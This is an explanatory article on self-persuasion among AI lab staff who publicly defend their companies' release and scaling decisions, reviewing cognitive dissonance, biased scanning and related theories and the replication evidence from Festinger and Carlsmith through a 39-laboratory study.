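# Self-persuasion from publicly defending an employer's position

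## What self-persuasion is and how it could affect AI lab staff

Self-persuasion happens when arguing for a position changes the speaker's own belief about it. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1950s, mostly by asking students to argue one side of a question and then measuring what they believed. More recently, economists have looked for it in mock trials, sales games and debating tournaments. The effect matters most where the same people speak for an organization and judge the thing they speak about. A lawyer who argues a client's case also has to advise the client on whether to settle. A researcher at an AI company may help estimate how dangerous a model is, and then go on a podcast to explain why the company released it.

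An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains its own large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In a release decision, a lab decides whether outsiders may use a model and, if so, which outsiders, when, and with what safeguards. In a scaling decision, it decides whether to train the next model with more computing power and data, which usually makes the model more capable.

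Staff in several roles defend these decisions in public. Executives write essays and testify at hearings, policy staff brief legislators, and researchers give long podcast interviews or argue with critics on social media under their own names. A shift in belief would be fairly harmless in a spokesperson with no say over releases, but more serious in someone who writes the lab's risk assessments. No published study appears to have measured self-persuasion inside an AI lab, so any claim about these people must be inferred from other settings.

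### Persuading oneself and being persuaded by others

Self-persuasion differs from ordinary persuasion in that the source and the recipient are the same person (Abeywickrama, 2020, *Pro-Attitudinal Advocacy, Depolarization, and Communicative Intentions*). *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, lists some advantages this has over a message from someone else. People correct less for information they have produced themselves. They do not feel pressured, so they do not resist. And they naturally choose the arguments they find most compelling.

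In *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, a field experiment by Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020), people followed a rule more often both when researchers gave them arguments for it and when researchers asked them to think of their own. But only those who relied on their own arguments rated the rule as more important than a control group did. By analogy, an employee who reads the company's blog post about a release and the colleague who wrote it might act alike afterwards but believe different things. A sense of control also seems to affect how people are persuaded. In *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift*, people who had just experienced high agency were more open to self-persuasion, while those who had experienced low agency were more open to persuasion by an authority. If that carries over to AI labs, a researcher who volunteers for an interview is more open to self-persuasion than one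 who recites the communications team's talking points.

Psychologists also use the term "self-persuasion" for deliberate attempts to convince oneself. Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012), in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, distinguish these attempts from arguing to convince another person, and only the latter resembles what lab staff do in public.

Many of the classic experiments used counterattitudinal advocacy, arguing for a position one did not hold beforehand. Lab staff seldom do this. They mostly engage in proattitudinal advocacy, arguing for a position they already hold. Abeywickrama describes this as far more common in everyday life and much less studied. It usually pushes people further in the direction they already lean, but they tend to moderate their view if they learn that only a minority shares it, or if they have little confidence in the arguments they produced.

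Staff will often agree with only part of the position they defend. A researcher may sincerely think that the latest release was fine but feel uneasy about the next training run, and one interview can easily cover both. Experiments in which people argue against their own views are relevant mainly to her answer about the training run.

### Four reasons an employee may agree with the company

If a survey showed that lab employees rate their company's releases as safer than outside experts do, self-persuasion would be one possible explanation, but probably not the first to consider.

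The simplest alternative explanation is selection, where believers joined and doubters stayed away. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on an online forum, gives a toy example. A company can either take an action with a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share. People's guesses about the risk vary, and the company hires those who guess low. Its whole staff then sincerely backs the dangerous option, though nobody has changed their mind. In a comment on the essay, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao wrote that "selective hiring is very real", that many people worried about extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. This is one insider's guess, but it is directly about AI lab staff.

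Departures can change a team's average view as much as hiring can. If eight people on a team of ten estimate a risk at 12% and the other two estimate it at 52%, the average is 20%. If those two resign, the average drops to 12%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Employees' views can also change through learning. They see test results, incident reports and details of safeguards before outsiders do, and a low estimate of risk may be the right response to that evidence. Beliefs that employees adopt because of colleagues' arguments also count as learning in a loose sense, since they came from someone else, whether or not they are true.

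An employee may also say one thing and think another, which social scientists call preference falsification. In June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that almost all the frontier lab researchers she had asked off the record had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, and that most expected few jobs to be left. Sun keeps her sources anonymous, so nobody can compare their private answers with their public ones. Her interviews are still a reason to consider the setting in which researchers are asked such questions.

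Self-persuasion is the remaining possibility: defending the company's line changed the belief.

Money complicates this, since salary and shares might also bias a person's judgement. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes considering a job on a frontier lab's safety team. He reasoned that most safety people who join probably think the incentives will affect them less than others, and that he should not trust the same thought in himself. So he promised several people close to him that he would donate any pay from such a job beyond what a less lucrative one would offer. Financial influence would start with the job offer, before anyone speaks in public, and would also affect colleagues who never do.

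### An invented case: from 20% to 12%

In January, a researcher at a lab estimates a 20% chance that a planned release will cause serious harm. Over the year, she defends the release in a dozen interviews. By December, her estimate is 12%.

Selection cannot lower one person's estimate, but it can explain why she is the person we are looking at. Perhaps the company chose a speaker who was already moving toward its position, or colleagues who grew more worried stopped accepting invitations. The explanations lead to different expectations about three things one could in principle observe.

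| Explanation | When her estimate falls | Colleagues with the same information who never speak in public | Her anonymous answer, or her answer with a prize for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before the interviews, if the company picked someone already changing her mind | No change caused by her interviews; the group average may drop as worried people leave | 12% |
| Learning | When test results or other news arrive, whatever her interview schedule | They fall towards 12% too | 12% |
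| Preference falsification | Only the public figure falls, once candour becomes costly | Their private estimates stay near 20% | Near 20% |
| Self-persuasion | After she takes on the task of defending the release | They stay near 20% | 12% |

An anonymous answer would expose pretence but would leave both learning and self-persuasion at 12%. Answers from colleagues who haven't publicly defended the position could distinguish between those two. In practice, the results of each test would be less clear than those in the table.

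The effect can begin before the first interview. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied tournaments where debaters are randomly assigned a side and then have 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debates began, the two sides' factual beliefs already differed by about 7 percentage points. The researcher's views may therefore start to shift once she agrees to the interviews and begins rehearsing answers. People can also learn from speaking, since critics ask hard questions. In the online tournaments, debaters could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after the hour-long debate, up from 2.8 before it. Across all the tournaments, however, the gap in beliefs showed no clear change after the debates.

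Silent colleagues make a poor comparison group because people choose whether to speak. According to *Belief in the immutability of attitudes both increases and decreases advocacy* (2016), people who are more certain of their attitudes are generally more willing to try to persuade others. Staff who appear on podcasts would then tend to be those who were already confident. But in three experiments in *When in Doubt, Shout!*, people whose confidence in a cherished belief had just been shaken argued for it more than others did. Some speakers may therefore be trying to reassure themselves. These two tendencies would bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger in a lab.

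Paying for accuracy is weaker than it sounds. Schwardmann and colleagues used a rule under which a person who reports a probability of *r* percent wins a prize with probability

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²,

where *R* is 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Honest reporting gives the best odds, but only just. Suppose the researcher privately believes 20%. Reporting 20% gives her an 84.0% chance of the prize, by her own lights, and reporting 12% gives her 83.4%. If the prize is 50 euros, sticking to the public figure costs her 32 cents on average. Someone with a career at stake would pay that gladly. Anonymity, if she trusts it, is the better test of whether she means what she says. When Schwardmann and colleagues raised the debaters' prize tenfold, from 5 to 50 euros, they found no clear effect on self-persuasion.

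### How experiments isolate and measure the effect

Random assignment would be better than any of these comparisons. If chance decided which of the researchers willing to give interviews defended the release for a year and which stayed silent, the two groups would be balanced, on average, in prior belief, access to evidence, pay and temperament. If their estimates then differed by more than chance would produce, the speaking role would be the cause. Debating tournaments routinely assign sides at random, which is why Schwardmann and colleagues studied them. The two sides held the same factual beliefs before they knew their roles and different ones afterwards. Selection cannot explain that difference, and neither can learning, in the sense of getting closer to the truth, because the truth was the same for both sides. But even perfect random assignment would show only an average effect, not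 why this particular researcher moved from 20% to 12%.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The result is a standardized effect size, and its commonest form is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the debates, the raw gap in factual beliefs was 7.8 points and the standardized effect was 0.264, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen debater from the side in favour will hold a more favourable belief than one from the opposing side about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Because *d* depends on the spread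 of answers, an eight-point difference between speaking and silent researchers would give a *d* of 0.8 if estimates in the lab had a standard deviation of 10 points, and 0.2 if they had one of 40.

A single striking result may be luck, so other teams replicate the study, ideally with more participants. Some effects in this field have shrunk or failed to appear when studies were replicated. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 1995 bargaining experiment with effects of 1.087 and 0.932 on its two outcomes; a later team repeated it exactly and got 0.646 and 0.390. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) tested a famous method, induced compliance, across many psychology laboratories. Researchers using this method lead people to say or write something they disagree with and then measure their attitudes. The theory behind it predicts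 more attitude change in people who felt free to refuse. The team did not replicate that effect of choice, Vaidis told the Association for Psychological Science in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

Published studies also tend to overstate effects. Journals prefer clear positive findings, so studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Small studies make this publication bias worse, because a study with few participants usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has inflated its result. Sleegers (2024) reports in *When Replication Fails* that such underpowered studies are pervasive in research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are said to feel when their thoughts conflict.

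Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect of 0.180 across the three outcomes in their tournaments, about a fifth of the 0.867 average they report for seven earlier laboratory studies. They suspect the gap reflects publication bias and laboratory researchers' choice of unusually polarizing topics. Whatever the cause, it seems sensible to cut the laboratory figures by half or more before applying them to working professionals.

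## Explanations of why arguing for a view may change the arguer

Suppose two researchers at an AI lab, Ana and Ben, both think the company released its latest model a few months too early. Each goes on a podcast and says the timing was right. Ana volunteered for her interview, while Ben's manager told him to do his. Psychologists have at least five explanations for why either of them might come to view the release more favorably, and a sixth in which they would only report a more favorable view. The explanations differ on which of them would change more and on what would prevent the change.

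### Cognitive dissonance and self-perception

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, set out its reasoning in four steps. Ana knows that she thinks the release came too early and that she has publicly said otherwise, and these two pieces of knowledge clash. Whatever induced her to speak, such as pay or pressure from a boss, fits with what she said. Her total discomfort depends on the balance between the two:

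dissonance is a function of *D* / (*D* + *C*),

where *D* adds up the clashing thoughts and *C* the fitting ones. Finally, one way for her to reduce the discomfort is to change her mind about the release, and since she can't take the interview back, it may be the easiest.

If Ana's doubts have a weight of 4 and her reasons for speaking have a weight of 1, the ratio of her doubts to the total is 0.8. Ben has the same doubts, but his manager's order raises the weight of his reasons for speaking to 6, so his ratio is 0.4. Nobody can really measure these weights. They only illustrate why Festinger and Carlsmith expected the most change when the pressure is just enough to make someone speak, and less as it grows beyond that. A high fee would have the same effect as the manager's order. Psychologists use the term insufficient justification for the prediction that people should change more when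 they had little outside reason for what they said.

According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, later versions of the theory apply only when people feel free to refuse, believe that what they did causes harm, and feel responsible for it. Ana meets these conditions if she thinks that early releases hurt people and that her interview will make the next one easier. She probably doesn't meet them if she thinks podcasts never change anyone's mind.

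In a study across 39 laboratories, Vaidis, Sleegers and their colleagues failed to replicate the finding that people change their attitudes more when they feel they chose to write an essay against their own view. But people who wrote such an essay did end up closer to its position than people who wrote a neutral one. Arguing the other side therefore had an effect, though perhaps not because it caused dissonance. One limitation of the replication is that the group with less choice was simply told to write the essay, which is much milder than an order from a manager.

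In 1967, Daryl Bem offered a rival account that involves no discomfort. He argued that when people's inner sense of what they think is weak or unclear, they work it out much as an observer would, from what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it. A listener who hears Ana volunteer a defence of the release concludes that she believes in it, and Ana draws the same conclusion about herself when someone asks her a month later. Ben, and any listener who knew about his orders, would conclude very little about his beliefs from what he said.

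Bem's self-perception theory and dissonance theory lead to the same predictions about choice and pay, which made it hard to design an experiment that would decide between them. In *Dissonance and self-perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that self-perception explains the change in people's views when they argue for a position within the range they find acceptable, and dissonance explains it when they argue for one outside that range.

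If self-perception explains attitude change when people overstate a view they roughly hold, and dissonance explains it when they defend something they object to, then self-perception applies to most of what lab staff say in public. For example, a researcher who thinks a release was defensible might tell an interviewer that it was a great success, and later take that to be her opinion. Dissonance would apply if she had real objections to the next training run and defended it anyway. Self-perception should be weakest in people who already know what they think. Someone who wrote down a detailed risk estimate before the interview has little need to infer her view from what she said on air.

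### Biased scanning

Irving Janis and his colleagues investigated whether the process of making an argument changes the arguer's mind. In experiments that Janis and King published in 1954 and 1956, people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinions more than people who heard the speech or concentrated on delivering a prepared one. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by mentally rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments.

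Elms and Janis later developed this idea, which they called biased scanning, more fully. In their account, the arguer recalls and invents arguments for the assigned side and appraises them with an open mind, without the hostility or suspicion that an opponent's arguments usually provoke. This would not distort the beliefs of someone who remembered how one-sided the search had been and corrected for it, but Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debaters fail to do this.

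Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, tested the open-minded appraisal explanation directly. He asked 50 students at Ohio State University whether college education should be general or specialized, then told each to prepare to write in favour of an arbitrarily chosen side. Before writing, they judged whether each of ten statements about the issue was valid. Scores could range from −10 (every judgement favoured general education) to +10 (every judgement favoured specialization).

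Having to argue the other side apparently made students fairer to it. The average scores of the two camps were 7.95 points apart among students who expected to defend their own view, 5.44 in a comparison group with no essay to write, and 1.70 among students who expected to argue against their own view. The last gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

The students' opinions shifted even though they never wrote the essays. Among those who initially favoured general education, support for specialization averaged 10.15 on a 20-point scale if they expected to argue for it and 6.87 if they expected to argue against it. Greenwald concluded that "biased scanning" is a poor name, since the students who expected to argue against their own view were the least biased in the experiment. Those who expected to defend their own view accepted weak arguments for it and rejected good ones against it.

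Most lab staff are in the same position as those defenders. It is less clear that defending a view made the students more one-sided, because the difference between 7.95 and 5.44 could be due to chance. The finding is almost reassuring for someone like Ben, who has doubts. Preparing for the interview may get him to consider the company's arguments fairly for once, and some of the resulting change in his opinion would then be ordinary learning.

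Greenwald also warned that the effect may be limited to new information. People who have already learned a reply to an argument may gain nothing from a more open mind. Staff at AI labs have often heard the arguments about releases and scaling for years, so this kind of self-persuasion may be weaker in them than in students who had perhaps never thought much about college curricula. It might be stronger when a lab makes a new kind of decision and staff are still working out the arguments.

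On this account, how people prepare their case matters more than whether they agreed to make it. If Ben spends a weekend working out his own answers while Ana memorizes the communications team's, Ben's views should change more, unless he resents the order too much to take the arguments seriously. Pay should increase the change if it makes people work harder on their case.

That prediction about pay failed in the two experiments of *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy*, where higher payment affected neither which arguments people attended to nor how much their attitudes changed. Time did seem to affect which arguments they chose. When people could listen to only half of the material, they mostly chose arguments for the side they had to present, but when they had time for all of it, they turned first to arguments for their own view. A researcher with one evening to prepare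 a defense of her employer's position may therefore never get to the arguments against it.

### Shared reality and self-deception

Two further theories explain the change by the speaker's relationship to the audience. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, in *Shared Reality*, base their theory on people's need to see the world as others do. For example, colleagues who meet a new employee tend to form their impressions together, and each feels surer of an impression the others share.

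A shared reality in this sense has four conditions. People must perceive that they share a belief, feeling or judgement with someone else; behaving alike is not enough. What they share must be about something, such as the employee. The agreement must come from a suitable motive, such as wanting to understand the thing or to feel close to the other person. And they must feel that they have connected with the other person's view. The main evidence comes from experiments on the saying-is-believing effect, in which speakers fit a message to a listener and later remember its subject in a way that matches what they said.

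Trust in the audience should therefore strengthen the effect, while speaking only for money or on orders should weaken it. Ana, who likes the host and wanted to talk to him, is at greater risk than Ben. But the direction of change depends on what the host thinks. If he is worried about AI and Ana softens her defence to suit him, her own view should move towards his and away from her employer's. The other theories don't imply this as directly. A researcher who spoke mostly to worried legislators might gradually become more critical of the lab, while one who spoke mostly to investors might become more enthusiastic about it.

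The self-deception account applies when a speaker wants to win over an audience. Von Hippel and Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Conscious liars may give themselves away, and lying takes mental effort. If others discover the deception, they may punish a liar more harshly than someone who sincerely believed the falsehood. People who deceive themselves avoid these problems, and those who overrate themselves can also show more confidence than the facts justify.

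On this explanation, the effect should depend on how much the speaker gains by being convincing. Ben's orders would not protect him from changing his view if his promotion depends on how the interview goes, and Ana might be fairly safe if nothing depends on hers. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) paid people to persuade someone else in a particular direction, which according to Scientific American meant presenting a man called Mark in a good or a bad light. The participants processed information about him one-sidedly, came to believe what they had to argue, and were then more persuasive.

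Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher. Both findings support the idea that believing one's own case is useful. They are weaker evidence that self-deception evolved for this purpose, since a habit can be useful without having evolved for that use. The first step in the study by Smith and colleagues also closely resembles the one-sided handling of information that Janis had in mind, and the self-deception account adds a reason why people would do it.

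### Impression management

On the sceptical account, Ana's private belief need not change. Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, argue that experiments on attitude change embarrass people, because they have just misled someone, apparently of their own free will, and the experimenter knows it. They can't easily claim that they were forced, but they can excuse themselves by saying that they don't really disagree with what they said. The "attitude change" that the experimenter records is then a justification offered to an audience.

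Someone under orders already has an excuse, so Ana should report more change than Ben. A large payment usually also serves as an excuse, but Schlenker and colleagues predict that it increases reported change if it looks like a bribe. A person who takes $10 to write an essay and then strongly disagrees with it has admitted to saying something for money, which a person can avoid by claiming moderate views. In their three experiments, higher pay increased reported attitude change when people had reason to worry about seeming bribed, and reduced it when they did not. People also reported more change to an audience that had seen what they did. A critic who accuses a well-paid researcher of selling out may thus lead the researcher to state agreement with the company more emphatically.

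Impression management works only while nobody knows what the speaker thought before. If Ana had posted her doubts about the release online, suddenly supporting it would make her look as if she had been paid to change her mind. Impression management should therefore produce less reported change in researchers whose earlier views are on record.

Schlenker and colleagues' account covers unconscious attempts to control one's image, ingrained habits, and imagined audiences, so it does not imply that such people are always lying. This breadth makes the account harder to separate from dissonance than it first appears. According to *Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research*, psychologists sometimes confuse motives to maintain a state of mind with motives to get something from other people. An obvious example is confusing wanting to be consistent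 with wanting to look consistent, and Ana herself may not know which of these she is acting on.

### Comparing the predictions

The table shows how each condition should affect the amount of change, or the amount of reported change in the case of impression management. Several entries are extrapolations, because the theories' proponents did not discuss every condition.

| Explanation | Free choice | Higher pay | Being identifiable | Preparing one's own arguments | Trusting the audience | Gaining from being convincing |
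|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | More | Less | More | More, if it takes effort | Unclear | Less |
| Self-perception | More | Less | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Less |
| Biased scanning | More, if an order would cause resentment | More, if people work harder for it | Little effect | Much more | Little effect | More, if people work harder for it |
| Shared reality | More | Less | Little effect | Little effect | Much more | Less |
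| Self-deception | Little effect | More, if it depends on success | More | More | Little effect | Much more |
| Impression management | More | Less, unless it looks like a bribe | Much more | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Most of these explanations imply that Ana, the volunteer, should change more than Ben. Yet the evidence above that choice matters is weak, and people with no choice clearly do change. Greenwald's students and the debaters were assigned their sides. Everyone at a debating tournament knows that the sides are random, so a debater has nothing to justify and an observer would infer nothing from the speech. Biased scanning and self-deception fit these cases best. A lab probably shouldn't assume that its staff are safe from self-persuasion just because they speak on instructions.

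The explanations can be true together. Greenwald pointed out that dissonance is an explanation of why people who argue a side change their minds, while his own experiments concern how they do it. Ana might want to feel consistent, and she might achieve that through a one-sided search for arguments.

The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If biased scanning is the cause, Ana can counter it by studying the other side as thoroughly as her own. If dissonance is the cause, studying the other side might make the problem worse. Learning better objections to the release would strengthen her doubts, say from a weight of 4 to 6, which would raise the ratio in the formula from 0.8 to about 0.86 and put her under more pressure to explain the objections away. Letting her admit her doubts in the interview would make more sense, because she would have less of a contradiction to resolve.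 If impression management is the only cause, her private judgement is intact, and the lab needs a way to ask for it without making her justify the interview.

Even if biased scanning is the right explanation, studying the other side may not prevent self-persuasion if the speaker does it to win. Hearing their opponents did not clearly bring the debaters' beliefs closer together, perhaps because they were listening for points to rebut. A researcher who reads her critics the night before a podcast is probably also looking for points to rebut.

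## Experiments in which people argue an assigned side

### Speakers, listeners and readers

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King published an experiment on whether people who present a case aloud are more persuaded by it than people who only take it in. According to Joseph's 1970 master's thesis reviewing their work, *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, Janis and King had noticed that debaters often come to agree with a side they first opposed. They also knew of an army public-speaking course that seemed to have improved participants' morale.

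Janis and King asked participants to predict how many movie theaters would still be in business in three years, how large that year's meat supply would be, and when a cure for the common cold would arrive. About a month later, some participants had to present persuasive messages on these topics while others only listened, and then everyone made the predictions again. The speakers' predictions about theaters and meat moved significantly further than the listeners' did. On the cold cure, both groups moved about equally, but the speakers who had changed their estimates tended to be more confident in the new ones.

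These were beliefs about matters of fact, so they resemble a researcher's estimate of the chance of harm more closely than the attitudes in most later experiments do. But hardly anyone had a reason to care about them. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, varied the importance of the issue and found that improvised role playing changed attitudes more than passive exposure did only on the more important issue. So caring about a question doesn't obviously protect people from self-persuasion.

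Speaking differs from listening in at least two ways, since a speaker says the words in front of others and thinks up ways to make the case. King and Janis separated the two in 1956. People who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who read a prepared one, which suggests that thinking up the case matters more than saying it aloud. Festinger and Carlsmith accepted the result but thought the evidence for that explanation was "not altogether conclusive". A lab's policy chief at a hearing reads a prepared opening statement, as some of King and Janis's participants did, and then has to improvise when legislators ask questions.

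### Paid to call a dull task fun

Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford University to test the prediction that a small payment changes people's opinions more than a large one. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch as if the performance mattered. He then explained that some participants were told beforehand that the tasks were fun, and that the assistant who usually told them so had failed to turn up. He offered some students 1 dollar and others 20 dollars to stand in for the assistant then and perhaps again later. Those who agreed met a young woman, supposedly the next participant, who said a friend had called the experiment boring. Most of them assured her that it was very interesting. A control group did the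 tasks but was not asked to praise them.

A different person, who did not know the student's group, then interviewed each student for what was presented as a department survey of psychology experiments. On a scale from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable), the control group gave the tasks an average of −0.45, the 20-dollar group −0.05 and the 1-dollar group +1.35. The difference between the two paid groups is a *d* of about 0.70. Willingness to take part in a similar experiment followed the same order (−0.62, −0.25 and +1.20), though those differences were less certain. The groups did not differ in how much they thought they had learned, a question Festinger and Carlsmith included because the answer could not help anyone justify the lie. This makes it less likely that the 1-dollar students gave higher ratings just because they were in a better mood.

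To check whether the 1-dollar students had argued harder, Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations and had two raters who did not know the payments score the transcripts. The 20-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five measures, including persuasiveness, so better arguing did not go with more belief in this experiment. But the students had little room to discover new reasons, because they talked for only about two minutes, used a sheet of ready-made phrases, and described an hour they had just been through. A researcher who defends a release has to think up far more, because much of the case concerns harms that haven't happened yet.

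Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 students, a weakness that became common in the field: five were suspicious, two told the woman the truth, three refused the job, and one asked for her phone number to explain later. The group offered 1 dollar lost 7 of its 27 members, and the group offered 20 dollars lost 4 of 24. Someone who insists on telling the truth about a dull task is probably also unlikely to decide that it was fun, so removing such people can raise a group's average rating of the task without anyone changing their mind. Festinger and Carlsmith had themselves criticized Herbert Kelman's earlier pay experiment because only some participants complied, and more did so when the reward was larger.

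The imbalance here was only three students, but with 20 people per group, even a small imbalance could matter. The 95% confidence interval around that *d* of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3, so the true effect could have been very small or very large.

### From pay to free choice

Results that depended on pay had other possible explanations, so from the 1960s on researchers instead varied how much choice participants felt they had. FORRT credits this version to Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967). All participants argue against their own view, usually in a short essay. The experimenter reminds half of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to begin. The reminder takes away an excuse for arguing that side, much as the small payment did. Psychologists had called the earlier method forced compliance, and the new one became known as induced compliance.

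In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a typical experiment of this kind, on which Vaidis and Sleegers later based their replication. Thirty students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus wrote an essay. Ten argued for the ban after a reminder that they could refuse, ten argued for it on instruction, and ten freely argued against it. The first group changed its attitude far more than the other two, with a *d* of 2.40. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of that group would have moved further toward the ban than a random member of the others about 95% of the time. An effect that large is hard to believe when it comes from a brief reminder that students could refuse.

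Averages across many studies are lower but still large. Vaidis and Sleegers cite two meta-analyses of induced compliance. Kenworthy and colleagues (2011) found an average effect of 0.81, and Kim and colleagues (2014) found 0.51.

A meta-analysis can only average the studies it finds, and these were small. Sleegers and his co-authors listed 104 earlier essay experiments that varied choice. They averaged 16.66 people per condition, and the largest had 70. An experiment needs 86 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, which is typical in social psychology. With two groups of 17, that chance is only a little over 20%, and a difference is statistically significant only if the observed *d* is about 0.7 or more. If journals published only significant results from groups of that size, every published effect would be at least about 0.7, even if the true effect were 0.2.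 The actual average was lower, at 0.51, so some weaker results were published, but we can't tell from it how many others went unpublished.

### The 39-laboratory replication

Vaidis and Sleegers tried to remove these problems. Outside experts approved their design and main analyses before data collection began. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries then recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 were included in the main comparison. Most of the others were excluded because they had guessed the study's purpose or would not be at the same university the following year.

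In most laboratories, students answered a survey at least a week before the main session that included a question about whether their university should raise tuition fees. At the main session, they first did an unrelated task. They then read that a university committee was considering a substantial fee increase, already had enough arguments against it, and now wanted arguments in favor, whatever the writer's own opinion. Two laboratories used other unpopular proposals because the topic of fees did not suit their universities.

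The experimenter told one group that helping was "completely voluntary" and asked whether they were willing. These students also signed a form saying they would receive their credit or payment whether or not they wrote anything. A second group got the same assignment and was simply told to start. A third group heard the reminder about choice but suggested, in writing, other policies for future committees to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs and then immediately answered the question about fees again.

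| Average answer | Reminder of choice, essay for higher fees | Instruction only, essay for higher fees | Reminder of choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase beforehand (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, among students who answered both times | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
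| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Choice made no detectable difference. The two groups that argued for higher fees ended up almost equally supportive, with a *d* of −0.03 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. That interval excludes 0.51, 0.81 and even a small effect by Cohen's rule of thumb. The result held when Vaidis and Sleegers used a four-question measure of attitude, and when they left out students who had refused or written for the wrong side, as earlier researchers usually did. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories, so a few careless ones probably didn't hide an effect that the rest had found.

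Students who freely argued for the increase ended up more favorable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, with a *d* of 0.26 for their final attitudes and 0.31 for the change since the survey. The 0.26 is almost the same as the effect on factual beliefs in the debating tournaments. But the tournaments compared two sides that may have moved in opposite directions, while this experiment compared one side with people who argued neither, so the shift per person may have been larger here.

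The neutral group also moved, by 0.47 points, so almost half of the students' one-point change had nothing to do with arguing for the increase. The average started at about 1.6 on a scale that stops at 1, so random changes in people's answers would mostly have raised it. Reading that a committee was seriously considering the increase may also have made it seem more reasonable. Measuring only the essay writers, before and after, would have nearly doubled the essay's apparent effect. The invented researcher whose estimate falls from 20% to 12% over a year of interviews also has no neutral group for comparison, so part of that fall may have other causes.

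The students still opposed higher fees after writing the essay, averaging 2.60 on a scale with a midpoint of 5. They had moved from rejecting the increase almost completely to rejecting it slightly less.

### Was the choice manipulation strong enough?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the instructed group did not feel unfree. Their average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, and higher than in the earlier experiments that the Harmon-Joneses examined. If these students thought they could have refused, they may have felt dissonance too, in which case the two groups would change equally even if the theory is right.

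Sleegers and his co-authors repeated the comparison with 61 earlier studies and agreed that their instructed group had felt freer than most. But the instructed groups in nine of those studies had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. Psychologists have also never agreed whether the effect grows steadily with the feeling of choice or appears only above some threshold. If there is no threshold, a gap of two points on the nine-point scale should have produced at least some difference in attitudes. Sleegers and his co-authors conceded that the objection gives people a reason to be skeptical of their results.

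The students also seem to have taken the reminder seriously. Among those who heard it before arguing for higher fees, 11% refused or did not follow the instructions, compared with 6% of those who were only given an order.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the same data, sorting students by how free they said they had felt instead of by what the experimenter had told them. Students who wrote against their own view shifted their attitudes toward the essay's position only if they reported high freedom of choice. Pauer and colleagues take this as support for the original theory. They also suspect the old manipulation no longer works well, since researchers now stress that taking part is voluntary and people constantly make nominal choices, such as accepting cookies on websites.

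This reanalysis gives up the main advantage of an experiment, because only the reminder was randomly assigned, not how free students felt. Sleegers and his co-authors point out that students with strong opinions about fees may have felt more constrained by the task and also been harder to persuade. They add that in the neutral group, those who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory doesn't explain. The order of the questions is also a problem, because students rated their freedom after giving their attitude. Those who had become more favorable to the increase might therefore have concluded that they had written the essay willingly.

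The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students may have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, that the essays may have been too long, and that the unrelated task at the start may have made the whole matter seem less important. Sleegers and his co-authors reply that discomfort blamed on the pandemic should have eliminated the effect of the essay too, and that five minutes is not long. They also ask when anyone would see the effect of choice in daily life if a short task beforehand is enough to cancel it. This last reply matters most for AI labs, because a researcher usually gives an interview between other pieces of work, and an effect that delicate would be of little practical interest even if it exists.

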